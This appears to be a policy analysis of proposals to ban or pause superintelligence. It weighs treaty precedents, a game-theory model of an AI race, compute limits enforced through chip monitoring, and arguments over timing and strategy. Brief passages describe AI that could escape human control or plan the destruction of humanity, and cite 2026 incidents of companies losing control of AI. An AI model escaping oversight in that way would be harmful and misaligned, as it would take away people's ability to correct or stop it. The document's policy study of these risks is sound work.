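Advocates reply that existing AI could substitute for superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The treaty would let people keep using current models and developing narrow systems, such as self-driving cars.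 That might satisfy most customers, but not a company or an army that wants better AI than its rival has. In that respect superintelligence is more like landmines, which Finland wants for defence against Russia, than like CFCs, which hairspray makers could replace with other propellants.

### A rival that might not stop

The landmine treaty is also the closest precedent for an AI ban without China. Russia never joined the treaty, and five nearby countries left once they feared an invasion. Opponents of an AI ban expect a similar problem. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, warned in a statement against the Sanders and Casar bill that China would keep developing AI even if the United States stopped. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

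Unlike Russian mines, which endanger Russia's enemies, a superintelligence that nobody could control would also endanger the country that built it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to examine when this shared danger would put a pause in each country's own interest.

In a simplified example, two equally matched countries can each race or pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. Each country that races adds an independent 15 percent risk, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, of a catastrophe that hits both. If only one country races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning, but there is no risk of catastrophe if both pause. The best choice depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

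| Catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.3 times as large | Race | Race |
| Between 2.3 and 2.8 times | Pause | Race |
| More than 2.8 times | Pause | Pause |

In the first row, the countries race even though both might prefer a joint pause. In the second, a pause can last if each trusts the other. In the third, each would pause even if the other did not. Roussel and colleagues' full model adds a case in which one country is well ahead. The leader may pause because it has little to gain from taking risks, while the country behind races to overtake it.

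These results depend heavily on the 15 percent risk estimate. If leaders put the risk at 1 percent, a catastrophe would have to be about 49 times as bad as winning is good before either country would match the other's pause. Disbelief in the danger may therefore be a bigger obstacle than China, since a president who calls it a hoax has no reason to pause whatever China does. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

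The United States and China would also both have to see the terms as fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research that Hatz reviews. A freeze on AI could seem unfair to both countries. China might see it as protecting an American lead, and the United States might object to giving up that lead, which Scher and colleagues concede their treaty would require.

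### Checking that others comply

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspections, and chemical companies helped to test them. But a chemical plant is easier to find than a program that someone can copy in seconds. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track hardware instead, since training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Their treaty would prohibit training that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

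Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train today would take fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and developers could train it without approval. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". They think this restriction could be enforced because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But inspecting researchers' work is much more intrusive than inspecting factories.

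### Defining superintelligence in law

Human cloning raised a similar problem of definition, because American and British legislation left it unclear what counted as an embryo. But a doctor who implants a cloned embryo knows that it is cloned, whereas an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

Comparing AI with people does not give a clear line either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines superintelligence relative to human performance, but notes that a system's abilities may be uneven across tasks. It also suggests that a system that only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. It considers an alternative definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans would barely improve its results. That would be difficult to prove in a criminal trial, though it may be a reasonable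 definition for researchers. Companies would also have a strong reason to argue over the wording. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as an example of how people can exploit unclear definitions.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so they rely on the limits on training, and would presume that anyone who broke the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. The American rider on embryo editing similarly blocks an observable step, an application to the Food and Drug Administration. But the rider closely fits the activity Congress wanted to stop, while a limit on computing would catch some harmless models and, as algorithms improved, miss some dangerous ones.

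### Harm that scientists forecast

Legislators acted on CFCs before anyone had reliably measured a loss of ozone, so they can respond to a forecast. But several independent groups could calculate ozone loss from known chemistry, and scientists could later check the results with instruments. Estimates of extinction risk from AI are mostly expert judgment. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent estimate on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. These surveys are evidence that concern is common, but not evidence that it is justified. The security incidents of 2026 are some direct evidence that companies can lose control of AI, but not that extinction would follow.

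Scher and colleagues cite another precedent, an international protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people. They acknowledge that it does not prohibit testing, although governments adopted it to keep a new weapon from coming into use. The protocol also covers one narrow device that had no large civilian market.

### The case against banning technologies

Some opponents object to technology-specific laws in general. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson describes a recurring pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson argues that these laws usually turn out badly because legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology, large companies shape the rules, and agencies struggle to update them. For example, Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, and Bluesky, a small competitor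 to the main platforms, stopped operating there. Dickinson prefers general laws about fraud, injury and contracts, which courts can adapt to new cases.

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Grady and Castro expected fear of AI that generates text and images to fade as people got used to it, as fear of novels, films and recorded music had. In the 1920s, newspapers blamed jazz for suicides and murder, and one physician blamed it for tooth decay. Grady and Castro therefore advised legislators to wait until the panic was over.

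Their history has the same selection problem as the advocates'. They chose creative technologies that people eventually accepted, but a list that included CFCs and poison gas would show that some fears are justified. Their theory also has no timetable, so it is hard to say whether the alarm in Congress three years later is evidence against it.

The claim that regulation protects established companies applies to some parts of the Sanders and Casar plan better than others. A permanent ban on superintelligence would hurt the leading companies most, because they are closest to building it. But a pause would protect them from being overtaken if companies could still sell existing models. Large companies may also find it easier to obtain the federal charter that the bill would later require.

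Advocates' best reply to Dickinson is that courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, which would be too late if the harm were extinction. How persuasive this is depends on how likely extinction seems. ITIF, whose president is the Castro named on the 2023 report, calls AI's benefits tangible and many of the worst risks speculative.

Opponents have a stronger case when they say that the Sanders and Casar bill would reach today's systems. Reason notes that companies could dispute whether AI "greatly" accelerates their research, but that the bill also covers any capacity to "automate" it. The bill would apply even to models that a company uses only internally. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids part of this problem by allowing people to keep using existing models. But training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computing as the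 treaty would allow, so nobody could lawfully repeat it. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

### What pause advocates disagree about

One dispute is whether to ask for a total ban or a narrow first step. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Two historical cases give some support to starting small. Congress stopped landmine exports before it restricted the Army's use of landmines, and the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol.

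The best argument for a total ban is that a partial one may not reduce the danger. If governments limit only computing power, AI can keep improving through better algorithms, and the reverse is also true. A first step can also reduce the pressure for a second, as happened when the public lost interest in CFCs after the spray-can ban. But even Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency. A first step is probably most useful when it creates something that later steps need, such as a register of AI chips.

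Advocates also disagree about whether to begin with the risk of extinction or with nearer harms. That risk is the main reason to ban superintelligence in particular, and legislators who hear mostly about electricity bills or chatbots for children may pass laws on those subjects and move on.

But warning of extinction seems to be a poor way to recruit the public. In a trial with 3,467 British adults, the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index and extinction scored 14. Scher and colleagues suggest pointing out that a halt would also help with mass unemployment and misuse. That could bring in people who do not fear extinction, though many of them might settle for something much weaker than a ban.

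The choice between lobbying legislators and mobilising the public depends partly on the stage a proposal has reached. Lobbying is cheap and suits a subject on which most members have no firm opinion, as landmines were for Senator Leahy's colleagues and AI was for the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed. But party leaders or companies may later press supportive legislators to back down, and voters who care about the issue can give those legislators a reason not to. Public pressure may therefore matter most in a contested vote, but advocates cannot wait until then to start organising, because a movement large enough to affect elections takes years to build.

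The last dispute is whether to prepare legislation now or wait for a serious incident. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional ability to halt AI development, before deciding whether to use it. They argue that even people who oppose a halt today should want that ability. Kingdon's theory of policy windows supports preparation, and so does the history of nuclear weapons. Hatz cites research finding that governments seriously considered radical plans for international control between 1944 and 1951, but that the opportunity soon passed. The Baruch Plan failed even though it was ready in time, so preparation was not enough.

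Waiting to legislate is riskier for AI than it was for most earlier technologies. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, Scher and colleagues argue, governments have to control how people use it as well as what developers train next. By then more chips may be in places that nobody monitors, and the first serious incident could do irreversible harm. There is still a reasonable case for waiting, because a bill written too early may set the wrong limits and gives companies time to organise and parties time to take opposite sides. Legislators would also learn from an incident which danger they need to address. Advocates can avoid some of the problems of acting early by drafting a text, testing ways to monitor chips and finding sponsors in both parties before they ask for a vote.
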